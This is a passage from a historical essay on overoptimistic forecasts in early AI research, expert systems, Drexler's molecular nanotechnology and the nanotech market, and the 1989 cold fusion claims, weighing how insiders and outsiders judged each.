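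Minsky had an obvious reason to disown the remark quoted in Life, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. In the 1990s Minsky recalled that he had agreed with John McCarthy, a fellow founder, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so his recollection is weak evidence of what he thought in 1970. The case against the early builders hardly needs the Life quotation, because Minsky also made a wrong prediction in 1967, in a published work whose wording nobody disputes.

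### Shannon, Pierce and Dreyfus

Some of the people best placed to judge did not share this optimism. Shannon, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, one in which no single component did an easily described job. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

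John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, spoke at the same 1961 panel and began by admitting that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He accepted for the sake of argument that a machine could do this and asked about timing, the weakest part of the optimists' case.

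The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing. He described a recurring pattern in AI research, in which an early success led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way. He argued that people use context to resolve ambiguity in language and recognise objects through processes they aren't aware of, and he saw no sign that programs did anything similar. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and judge that he was often right for the right reasons.

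Dreyfus was wrong to treat these difficulties as limits on what computers could do. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers, that researchers could not yet work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run they would have to think about non-digital ones. Digital computers have since beaten the best humans at chess and at Jeopardy!, a quiz show full of wordplay. They also translate between languages, and language models can now do much more. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, saying that he used words loosely and often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the hand-written symbolic rules of the 1960s. On that reading, systems that learn from data don't refute him. But Deep Blue still counts against him, because it played chess by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them, a method much like those he distrusted.

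Armstrong and colleagues think a reasonable reader in 1965 would have sided with the experts against Dreyfus, who was contradicting them without relevant training. Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have sided with the sceptics after more than forty hours of study, but admits he can't be sure. Being an outsider did not guarantee insight. In a 1961 book, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued, largely from a theorem in mathematical logic, that machine intelligence was impossible. Muehlhauser found the book so unpersuasive that he stopped after four chapters.

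### The 1972 survey

Only one known survey from this period asked researchers when they expected human-level AI. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reports the answers that 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field gave in 1972. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the counts for the 63 who answered the question about dates.

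| Years until human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

By Muehlhauser's calculation, 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that (though 26 out of 63 is closer to 41%). The famous quotations give a very different impression. Simon's twenty-year forecast was a minority position in this group, and only one of the 63 respondents expected human-level AI within a decade.

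Quoted predictions mislead because scientists who expected an intelligent machine within ten years were more likely to publish a forecast than those who expected none for half a century. Most early AI papers made no forecast. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the main collection of old AI predictions holds only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so this survey contains almost six times as many.

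The survey can't show what the field thought in 1957, however. By 1972 researchers had seen fifteen years of disappointments, and some of the respondents may once have agreed with Simon. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about the method, including whether Michie ran the poll himself. The answer options were also coarse. A respondent who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50, which could have made the group's forecasts look later than they were. Nobody seems to have asked how sure the respondents were.

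Their answers have proved more accurate than the founders' forecasts. The seventeen who chose 20 years or less were plainly wrong by 1992. The middle answer, 50 years, pointed to 2022, and how far it missed depends on how one defines human-level AI. Michie, who led the AI department at Edinburgh, was hopeful about the near term. He wrote that complete working models "at the most primitive level" seemed not very far off, but he put off discussing the step from there to near-human performance.

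### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence and belief in it fall sharply. Many histories date the first to the 1970s and trace it to three events. In 1966 a committee the US government had set up to examine machine translation reported that no one had translated general scientific text by machine and there was no immediate prospect of it. The report's lead author was Pierce, who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait. The government then cancelled its translation projects. Michie later explained that the work had gone wrong because researchers assumed a machine could translate a text without understanding what it was about.

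The second event was a report by the mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's Science Research Council, published in 1973. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) presents it as a general survey that the council needed because funding applications were increasing. Haigh says the real purpose was to justify withdrawing support from Michie's laboratory. Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and on the brain but opposed the attempt to join them in a general science of machine intelligence. The government then ended support for AI at all but two universities.

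American defence funding also became harder to get. In 1973 Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from paying for work without a direct military use, and the agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA. Congress was worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War. Its decision had little to do with whether Simon's forecasts had come true, so the cuts were not simply a punishment for hype.

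Historians disagree about when this winter began, and some doubt that it happened. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig covers 1966 to 1973 under the title "A dose of reality". Other accounts start the winter in 1973 or 1974. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". By Haigh's count, membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew during the supposed winter, from about 1,240 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978.

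The dates differ largely because the historians are measuring different things. Grants to a few famous laboratories became less generous, and people from those laboratories later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, the number of researchers elsewhere grew quickly. By almost every account, belief that human-level AI was imminent fell. In the collection he used, Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years" and needed "1.7 Einsteins".

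### Expert systems

When enthusiasm returned around 1980, it was for something much more modest, the expert system, a program that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A set of if-then rules held the specialist's knowledge, and an "inference engine" applied them. The engine could start from the known facts and apply rules until it reached a conclusion, or start from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and check whether the facts supported it.

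People called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that had produced it and asked the expert for a correction. Michie illustrates the usefulness of such knowledge with Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. One ether had 11,428,365 possible structures. Dendral's rules and one kind of measurement cut these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left only one.

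The leading commercial example was XCON, also known as R1. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which used it to turn customers' orders into workable computer configurations. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that XCON began with 480 rules and that DEC credited it and a related system with saving more than $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use and estimated its savings at $10 million a year. Senator cites estimates that investment had reached about $1 billion a year by 1985.

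Governments also invested, largely out of fear of Japan. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, who had led the work on Dendral, campaigned successfully to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in television sets. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Feigenbaum was both a builder and a promoter of the technology, and he co-founded three companies in the field. The United States responded with an industrial research consortium and, in 1983, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at military products such as self-driving vehicles. Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

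Most of these promises concerned narrow products. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but leans towards that view, and the near-absence of forecasts of human-level AI supports him. A 1982 Fortune article opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but even it went on to describe how hard it was to make simple programs work. The clearest exception was Cyc, a project to write down enough everyday knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. The failure of expert systems is therefore good evidence that insiders overrated a product's market, but much weaker evidence of how they judged human-level AI.

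### The warning of 1984 and the bust

Researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" at the height of the boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the field's 1984 conference. The moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, described "deep unease" among researchers who had been around for more than a few years. His worst case for the next five years was that self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would give up on its Fifth Generation project, every start-up would collapse, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI.

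Roger Schank, also of Yale, admitted that a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. He had answered that he could do it in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience. He also described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems. The developer believed that such programs already held everything a person knew. Schank had to tell him that nobody knew how to do that yet. (An old version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* has Minsky giving the warning alongside Schank, but the transcript doesn't list him as a speaker.)

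These warnings were not quite forecasts. Drew McDermott said he didn't think his scenario, or even a milder version, was very likely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some failures but thought government money would probably keep coming. John McDermott, who designed XCON and was the builder with the greatest commercial success, was among the least worried people on the panel. He doubted that disappointed customers would turn against the field, and thought they would become better informed. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than his own, he named several but didn't know how much money they were saving.

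Much of Drew McDermott's worst-case scenario then happened. DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, though some of the research behind it later proved useful. The market for specialised AI workstations collapsed the same year, as cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. The Fifth Generation project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s, and researchers began avoiding the term "AI" in their proposals. McDermott was too gloomy about the start-ups, as some of the best-known survived until other firms bought them in the late 1990s. But the panel as a whole had underrated the danger it had met to discuss.

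Expert systems failed commercially partly because they gave unreliable answers at the edge of their knowledge, couldn't learn, and needed people to keep rewriting their rules. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. If the company's savings were still about $40 million a year, that was nearly $680,000 per maintainer, so the systems probably still paid for themselves, but few other companies had a problem that suited the technology so well. Senator adds that even a perfect program for medical diagnosis wouldn't have saved doctors much time, because diagnosis is a small part of their work.

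Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. They produced impressive prototypes, won their inventors the top prize in computer science, and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. Relational databases became standard equipment in large companies and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses. Oracle later added rule-based processing to its database as one feature among many.

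## Nanotechnology: the molecular assembler and the trillion-dollar market

Unlike expert systems, which already existed when people oversold them, the most ambitious form of nanotechnology has only ever existed in calculations and computer models. Even so, its supporters gave dates for its arrival.

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of a few atoms. From the 1980s people used "nanotechnology" for two different promises about engineering at that scale. The first was the molecular assembler, a proposed machine that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. The second was a broad programme of materials science, covering coatings, catalysts, computer chips and drugs. The US government began promoting it heavily in 2000 through its National Nanotechnology Initiative, and officials forecast a market worth a trillion dollars a year by 2015. Whether nanotechnology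 met its forecasts depends largely on which of the two the word refers to.

### How an assembler would work

Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described the molecular assembler in *Engines of Creation* (1986). *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) summarises the book as claiming that assemblers would build anything with absolute precision and no pollution, open the solar system to settlers and make people nearly immortal. The website Nanotechnology Now, also paraphrasing Drexler, adds nearly free consumer goods and an end to famine. Unlike most promoters, Drexler also publicised the dangers, warning that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth.

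Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid and let heat knock them together. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule on the end of an arm and press it against a chosen spot. In one of Drexler's examples, the arm holds a carbon atom by a double bond and moves it to a strained part of the object being built, where the carbon bonds to the object. The arm then twists 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls away, which breaks the other half and leaves the carbon behind. A computer would direct millions of such steps, conveyors would bring fresh molecules, and larger arms would join the small parts into bigger ones.

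Drexler argued from physics that holding the molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never meet. Natural vibration would bring the right ones together in the right orientation more than a trillion times a second, so he thought an arm could complete about a million reliable steps each second. He also argued that parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often, so a factory made of them would produce a million times as much for its weight.

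Drexler had a working example in ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells by joining small molecules in the order that genetic instructions specify. He took the idea of doing this with machinery from a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, who imagined factories building smaller factories.

A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to deposit it. Drexler's original solution was for assemblers to copy themselves. An assembler containing a billion atoms could copy itself in about 17 minutes, and after ten hours of doubling there would be some 69 billion assemblers, weighing around a milligram in total. Ten hours later they would weigh nearly a hundred tonnes, if the raw material lasted. This exponential growth explains both the promise of nearly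 free goods and the fear of machines that nobody could stop. By 2003 Drexler was proposing desktop "nanofactories" with no free-roaming machines, though they could still build more nanofactories.

The molecular assembler had been only partly designed. Platt (1993), in *Nanotech*, described a robot arm of about four million atoms that Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle were designing. More than 62 billion such arms would fit on a square inch, but the arm was only a design. Kurzweil, in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, a sympathetic account, credits Drexler with showing that each main component could exist, including a mechanical computer whose molecular "locks" would switch 20 billion times a second. He concedes that nobody had fully specified a design for the whole assembler.

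*It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, an article in MIT Technology Review, argued that models showed no conflict between the assembler and physical law, and compared the assembler to the computer. Inventors knew the principle of the electrical relay in the 1820s, but nobody built a computer from relays until more than a century later, because they lacked a good theory of computation. The comparison supports the claim that an assembler is possible, but gives little reason to expect one soon.

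### The forecasts of 1995

In 1995 Wired magazine asked five specialists when the first molecular assembler would appear.

| Forecaster | Field | Date for the assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley | Chemistry | 2000 |
| Robert Birge | Chemistry | 2005 |
| J. Storrs Hall | Computer science | 2010 |
| Eric Drexler | Molecular nanotechnology | 2015 |
| Donald Brenner | Materials science | 2025 |
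| **Average** | | **2011** |

All five predicted dates were too early. They span a quarter of a century, so the group was less united than the average makes it look. Drexler had more at stake in the assembler than anyone else on the list, but he gave the second-latest date. Smalley gave the earliest, and within six years he was saying publicly that such a machine was physically impossible.

Smalley may have changed his mind, but he may also have meant something different by "assembler". Wired also asked the same people when a molecular-scale computer would be built, and Smalley said 2100. Drexler put the computer only two years after the assembler, which makes sense if an assembler can build almost anything. Smalley expected a century between them, so he was probably thinking of a much more limited machine, in which case the poll averaged answers to different questions.

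Also in 1995, the magazine Extropy published "Future Forecasts" from seven contributors. Reboil's *Extropy* lists them as Drexler, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, FM-2030 (a futurist who had changed his name), Mark Miller, Max More and Nick Szabo. The Extropians were libertarians who wanted to use technology to transcend human limits, and some of them later contributed to the origins of digital money. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, revisited the forecasts, which included dates for indefinite lifespans and for machines that would consume asteroids and reproduce.

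Drexler came last of the seven. He had expected that by 2026 complete assemblers would exist, doctors could revive people frozen after death, and human minds would be running on computers. None of this has happened. The ranking needs some care, though, because when an event hasn't occurred, whoever named the latest date looks best, even if their reasons were no better. Drexler's three forecasts are also closer to one than to three, because he expected assemblers to make the other two possible.

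If the nanotechnology Drexler forecast all arrived by the 2050s, he would have been wrong about the wait only by a factor of two, but anyone who misses a deadline can use Amara's law to make a similar defence. A fairer point in his favour is that in 1986 he forecast a worldwide system of linked documents within a decade, and the World Wide Web arrived on time.

An earlier forecast by Drexler is easier to score because it was about computers. In 1993, according to Elon University, he expected devices to shrink to the size of molecules around 2015, so that "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". A good phone in 2015 could do as many calculations per second as somewhere between a few and a few dozen supercomputers from 1993. Drexler was right about the direction of change but overestimated its size by a factor of at least tens of thousands.

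Other enthusiasts kept setting dates after the first ones had passed. In 2006 the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast full molecular manufacturing by 2025, according to *Futurism resources* from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology. Kurzweil expected to wait 19 years, almost as long as the 20 Drexler had expected in 1995.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He directed a new $33 million nanotechnology centre at Rice University, as MIT Technology Review reported, and was a leading campaigner for a national research programme. In September 2001 he raised two objections to the assembler in Scientific American.

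Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that a machine couldn't fully control a chemical reaction. A reaction involves perhaps a dozen atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and the machine would have to hold every one of them. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for them all. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it, so the machine often couldn't let go.

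Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003, which the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News printed that December with three further letters. He said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need no separate fingers because bonds to their neighbours already hold them in place. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, also work without fingers.

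This was a good answer to the objection as Smalley had put it. Smalley then made a different argument, which was better. He agreed that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work only in water, and that living things can't make silicon crystals, steel or copper. An assembler that worked in water could therefore make only roughly the materials found in living things, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry nobody knew, which he asked Drexler to explain.

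Drexler chose the dry version. He replied that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that he was proposing to add control over position to such reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, he argued, the designer could change the conditions or build something else. Smalley answered in his final letter that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one its designer wanted. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

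Drexler and Smalley's real disagreement was over how long that list is, and experiments can settle it. Both men claimed more than they knew. Smalley was wrong that enzymes can work only in water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that many also work in organic solvents. He also treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, but an unfinished design doesn't prove that. Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood "a decade of scientific scrutiny", but hardly anyone had tested it in a laboratory.

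Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and a committee of the US National Research Council published something close to one in 2006, *A Matter of Size*. The report supported neither Drexler's confidence nor Smalley's. The committee accepted that theorists could do the calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such a system could carry out, how fast it would work or how often it would make errors. It called for experiments.

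The quarrel was also about money and public opinion. Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had published a widely read essay in 2000 on the dangers of self-copying machines, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley attacked the assembler because he feared that such worries threatened government funding. Foresight was Drexler's organisation and hardly neutral, but Baum also reports that Smalley thought talk of the dangers put public support at risk. Smalley was an insider in one kind of nanotechnology and a critic of the other, and he had reasons to want the public to tell them apart.

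In his open letter, Drexler quoted Smalley's own rule of thumb that when scientists say something is possible, "they're probably underestimating how long it will take", and when they say it is impossible, they are probably wrong. Both men's 1995 forecasts did underestimate how long the technology would take. It is still an open question whether scientists are wrong to call molecular assemblers impossible.

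### What chemists have built since

Researchers have done some of what Smalley doubted, on a tiny scale. In 2003, a few months before the exchange appeared, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan pulled a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, using only mechanical force from the tip of an atomic force microscope, a fine needle that scans surfaces. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues used a related method to write the letters "Si" with twelve silicon atoms. That took about an hour and a half, or one atom every seven or eight minutes, several hundred million times slower than the rate Drexler had calculated.

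Other chemists work with molecules in solution. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a thread, picks up amino acids in order and joins them. It took more than a day to join three, while a bacterial ribosome adds fifteen or more each second. In 2017 the group described a molecular arm that controls which of four products forms by moving a piece of a molecule between two sites. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three pioneers of molecular machines such as switches and motors.

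Nobody has built, or come near to building, the kind of molecular assembler that supported Drexler's claims about free goods and space settlement. Leigh's arm, from 2017, positions part of a molecule, responds to instructions and builds a chosen product, and some news reports called it a molecular robot. If those abilities are enough to make it an assembler, Drexler's forecast of 2015 was only two years early. But the arm can't make a copy of itself or a piece of diamond, let alone a desktop factory.

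Biology has produced more practical progress than machinery has. In 2003 Drexler suggested starting with molecular machines that assemble themselves in solution, and named protein engineering as one route. Chemists can now design proteins that don't occur in nature, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. These proteins are useful, but so far they have not led to the dry, rigid factories Drexler described.

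Supporters still maintain that molecular assemblers are possible. *Nanotechnology's spring*, in Works in Progress, describes Storrs Hall's insistence that standard physics and chemistry allow the machines he imagines. It also estimates that his vision would mean an American economy of four quadrillion dollars a year, about 160 times its present size. Hall could be right about the physics even if the economy never achieves a hundredth of that growth. The historian W. Patrick McCray (2012) groups molecular manufacturing with plans for space colonies, as a continuation of an older faith in mechanical progress and industry. That helps explain why the idea appealed to engineers, though it has no bearing on whether the chemistry works.

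### A trillion dollars of what?

Drexler says that he introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s to describe work based on assemblers, though the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining. As chemists and materials scientists began using the word for their own work, Drexler renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing". His book had still helped to create their field. Smalley, who had good reason to deny it, wrote in 2003 that reading the book was "the trigger event" for his own work in nanotechnology.

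President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and by 2007 it was receiving about a billion dollars a year, according to a futurist quoted in The Rake (2007). Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, was the initiative's chief architect and therefore a promoter in the sense used here. He and William Bainbridge forecast in *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2001) that the world market for nanotechnology would exceed $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years.

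Roco based the trillion-dollar figure largely on what industry experts expected for their own sectors. It included about $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for electronics, $180 billion for drugs, $100 billion for chemical catalysts and $70 billion for aerospace. Those five add up to $990 billion, so nearly the whole forecast depends on what counts as nanotechnology in a few very large existing industries.

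Electronics shows the difficulty best. The initiative defined nanotechnology as work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres that exploits properties peculiar to that scale. Chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits for decades, and in the early 2000s the smallest features fell below 100 nanometres. If size is the only test, most of the chip industry then became nanotechnology. Worldwide chip sales were about $335 billion in 2015, so nearly a third of the trillion dollars could have come from an industry that would have shrunk its circuits anyway.

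The consultancy Lux Research popularized the broad way of counting, which includes the full price of any finished product that incorporates nanotechnology, however small a part nanotechnology plays in it. In 2004 Lux forecast that sales of such products would reach $2.6 trillion by 2014. Its later, government-funded study found that they had passed $1 trillion in 2013, so by this count Roco's forecast came true two years early.

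Suppose a carmaker sells a $30,000 car with a $100 scratch-resistant coating that contains $10 worth of nanoparticles. An analyst could honestly report $10, $100 or $30,000 of nanotechnology sales, depending on whether they counted the nanoparticles, the coating or the whole car. If they counted the whole car, about 33 million cars, fewer than carmakers sell each year, would make a trillion-dollar market, even though the nanoparticles in them would have cost only $330 million.

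BCC Research, another market research firm, counted more narrowly, including mainly nanomaterials and the tools and devices that depend on them. It put the world market at about $26 billion in 2014.

| What counts as a sale | World sales | The forecast of $1 trillion by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The full price of products containing nanotechnology (Lux Research) | Over $1 trillion in 2013 | Met two years early |
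| Nanomaterials, tools and devices (BCC Research) | About $26 billion in 2014 | Too high by a factor of nearly 40 |
| Products made by molecular assemblers | None | Not met at all |

Roco's forecast was broad from the start; he didn't widen it later. His figure for drugs assumed that about half of all pharmaceutical production would depend on nanotechnology. On its own terms, the forecast was probably a fair estimate of scale. But few people who heard "a trillion-dollar market" would have pictured ordinary computer chips and cars with better paint. They were more likely to imagine a trillion dollars of new goods, and by that standard the forecast failed badly.

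A narrow count, by contrast, can understate nanotechnology's value. Ten dollars' worth of catalyst may save a refinery thousands of dollars, but a narrow count includes only the ten. The most informative figure, which neither Lux's total nor BCC's measures, would be how much more buyers got, or how much less they paid, than they would have without the nanotechnology.

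## Cold fusion: a claimed discovery and the scientists who tested it

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah, announced at a press conference in Salt Lake City that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fusion, the joining of light atoms, normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Nobody can test a molecular assembler, because nobody has built one, but a well-equipped chemistry laboratory could repeat the cold fusion experiment, and scores of research groups did so within two months.

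The discoverers' own forecast was fairly restrained. In the University of Utah press release, Fleischmann said their discovery would be "relatively easy to make into a usable technology", but that they first had to understand the science and work out the economics. The university promised an "inexhaustible source of energy" in the headline. Observers called cold fusion "as important as the discovery of fire", according to Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024). Pons said the experiment had seemed to have a "one in a billion chance" of working. He and Fleischmann had paid for the early research themselves, so they probably believed what they announced.

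### The cell and the missing neutrons

Fleischmann and Pons filled a small cell with heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. They put in a palladium rod, surrounded it with platinum wire and passed a current between the two. The current split the heavy water, and deuterium soaked into the palladium, which can hold almost one hydrogen atom for every atom of metal. They hoped some of the deuterium nuclei in the metal would fuse.

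They reported more than 10 watts of extra heat from each cubic centimetre of palladium, lasting over 120 hours. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* adds that they came in one morning to find the rod melted and part of the apparatus destroyed. Cheves Walling, another Utah chemist, said that burning all the hydrogen the rod could hold would have produced less heat.

Measuring "excess heat" is difficult because the experimenter must account for the energy used to split the heavy water. If a cell draws 5 watts at one amp, about 1.5 watts go to splitting the water, and that energy leaves with the escaping gases, so the cell should give off 3.5 watts of heat. An experimenter who measures 4.5 watts has found 1 watt of excess heat. Fusion could explain it, but so could some of the gases recombining inside the cell and releasing their energy as heat. In most of the reported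 cases, the excess was smaller than the power allowed for splitting the water, so the cells gave off less heat than they took in as electricity.

The stronger objection came from nuclear physics. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they almost always produce either a neutron and a light form of helium or a proton and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. These two outcomes are about equally likely. A third, which produces ordinary helium and a gamma ray, occurs about once in ten million fusions. One watt of fusion power requires more than a trillion reactions a second, which would release nearly a trillion neutrons. By a rough calculation, a person standing a metre from an unshielded one-watt cell would absorb a fatal dose within hours. The experimenters were unharmed, and the neutrons they reported were about a billion times too few to account for the heat.

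Physicists also had a theoretical reason for doubt. Nuclei repel one another, and two must come within about a hundred-thousandth of a nanometre to fuse. Deuterium atoms in palladium sit about 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as in ordinary deuterium gas. Even in the gas, fusion is so slow that a mass as heavy as the sun would produce about one fusion a year, according to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a report to the US Department of Energy.

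Utah chemists suggested that deuterium nuclei were fusing into ordinary helium and passing their energy to the metal as heat, without emitting the usual gamma ray. Both fusion at room temperature and this new set of products would have been surprising. By November 1989, nobody had reported finding helium in the electrodes laboratories had examined.

### From the press conference to the panel

Fleischmann and Pons had a rival in Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, also in Utah. Jones was running similar cells and had found a faint neutron signal but no heat. According to a chronology from Montclair State University, Brigham Young and the University of Utah agreed on 6 March to publish simultaneously. The University of Utah, which had already applied for patents, held its press conference 17 days later, before either group's paper had appeared.

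Some scientists distrusted an announcement made this way, but others were hopeful. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that scientists at Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, met the physicist Edward Teller the next day to plan their own attempt. NZPA-Reuter's *Doubts about nuclear fusion claim* reported that a Dutch plasma physics laboratory had tried and failed within a week. Then two groups at Texas A&M University reported 10–25% more heat than they put in, and a Stanford group also reported excess heat. A team at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim after finding that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed.

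Opinion turned against cold fusion in early May, at meetings of physicists in Baltimore and electrochemists in Los Angeles. Nathan Lewis, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had looked for excess heat and radiation in various cells and found neither. He showed that an experimenter could mistakenly measure excess heat by putting the thermometer in the wrong place or failing to stir the liquid. He also criticised the calculation behind the most striking claim, that the cell produced more power than it consumed. Fleischmann and Pons had assumed a cell voltage of 0.5 volts, and Lewis thought the correct figure was about six times that.

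Researchers at MIT found that the gamma-ray signal Fleischmann and Pons had published as evidence of neutrons had the wrong shape and intensity. In Los Angeles the two chemists said they no longer had confidence in those measurements, but they stood by their heat measurements. A team from Yale and Brookhaven National Laboratory also challenged Jones's much weaker claim. Using similar equipment, they put the fusion rate at no more than a tenth of what he had reported.

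The Department of Energy's panel reported in November that five groups with results published or on the way to publication had found excess heat and thirteen had not. Unpublished reports were more evenly split, with eleven groups seeing heat or bursts of heat in some cells and thirteen seeing none. Someone who only counted laboratories might therefore have thought the question was open.

The panel had better evidence than the count. Most groups that reported heat and sent their cells or materials elsewhere did not have their results confirmed. On its visits, the panel never saw a cell that was said to be producing excess heat at the time. No laboratory had found enough fusion products to account for the heat it reported. The panel concluded that the evidence for a new nuclear process was "not persuasive" and advised against special funding, though it supported modest spending on careful experiments.

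It did not claim to have disproved cold fusion. Some sudden bursts of heat remained unexplained, and supporters could always say that an experiment that found nothing had failed to create the right conditions. But chemists had been wrong about palladium before. In 1926 Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters in Berlin reported that it had turned hydrogen into helium, but they retracted the claim the next year because the helium had come from the air.

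### Who were the insiders?

Fleischmann and Pons were builders, and the patents gave their university a financial interest too. Fleischmann was one of the world's leading electrochemists, with more than 240 articles and a fellowship of the Royal Society. He was well qualified to measure heat, but the claim also included a conclusion about nuclear physics, where he had much less experience. When critics attacked both parts, he and Pons gave up the nuclear measurements and kept the chemical ones.

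At first, chemists and physicists each tended to think the explanation lay in the other's field. Walling thought the heat was too great to be chemical, while a growing number of physicists suspected "some strange form of chemistry", according to Deseret News' *Scrapbook of the 20th century*. All five groups with published reports of heat used electrochemical cells and measured heat, and most of the null results on neutrons came from physicists.

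But chemists also tested and reviewed the claim, so it would be wrong to describe the affair as physicists overruling chemists. Caltech's attempt began "as a lark by a couple of postdocs in an electrochemistry lab" (*Quest for Fusion*, Engineering & Science, 1989) before it took over a nuclear astrophysics facility for months. Chemists at MIT and Bell Labs also found no heat. The government panel included Allen Bard and Larry Faulkner, who had written a standard textbook on electrochemistry.

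The chemists' results matter because some of the physicists had an interest in cold fusion failing. Researchers on conventional "hot" fusion, including those at MIT's Plasma Fusion Center, had budgets that a working cell would have threatened. A reader who discounted everything they said would still have had to explain Lewis's experiments. Outsiders who had the skill to run a cell but no stake in it gave the most useful evidence, and most of them had made up their minds within about six weeks.

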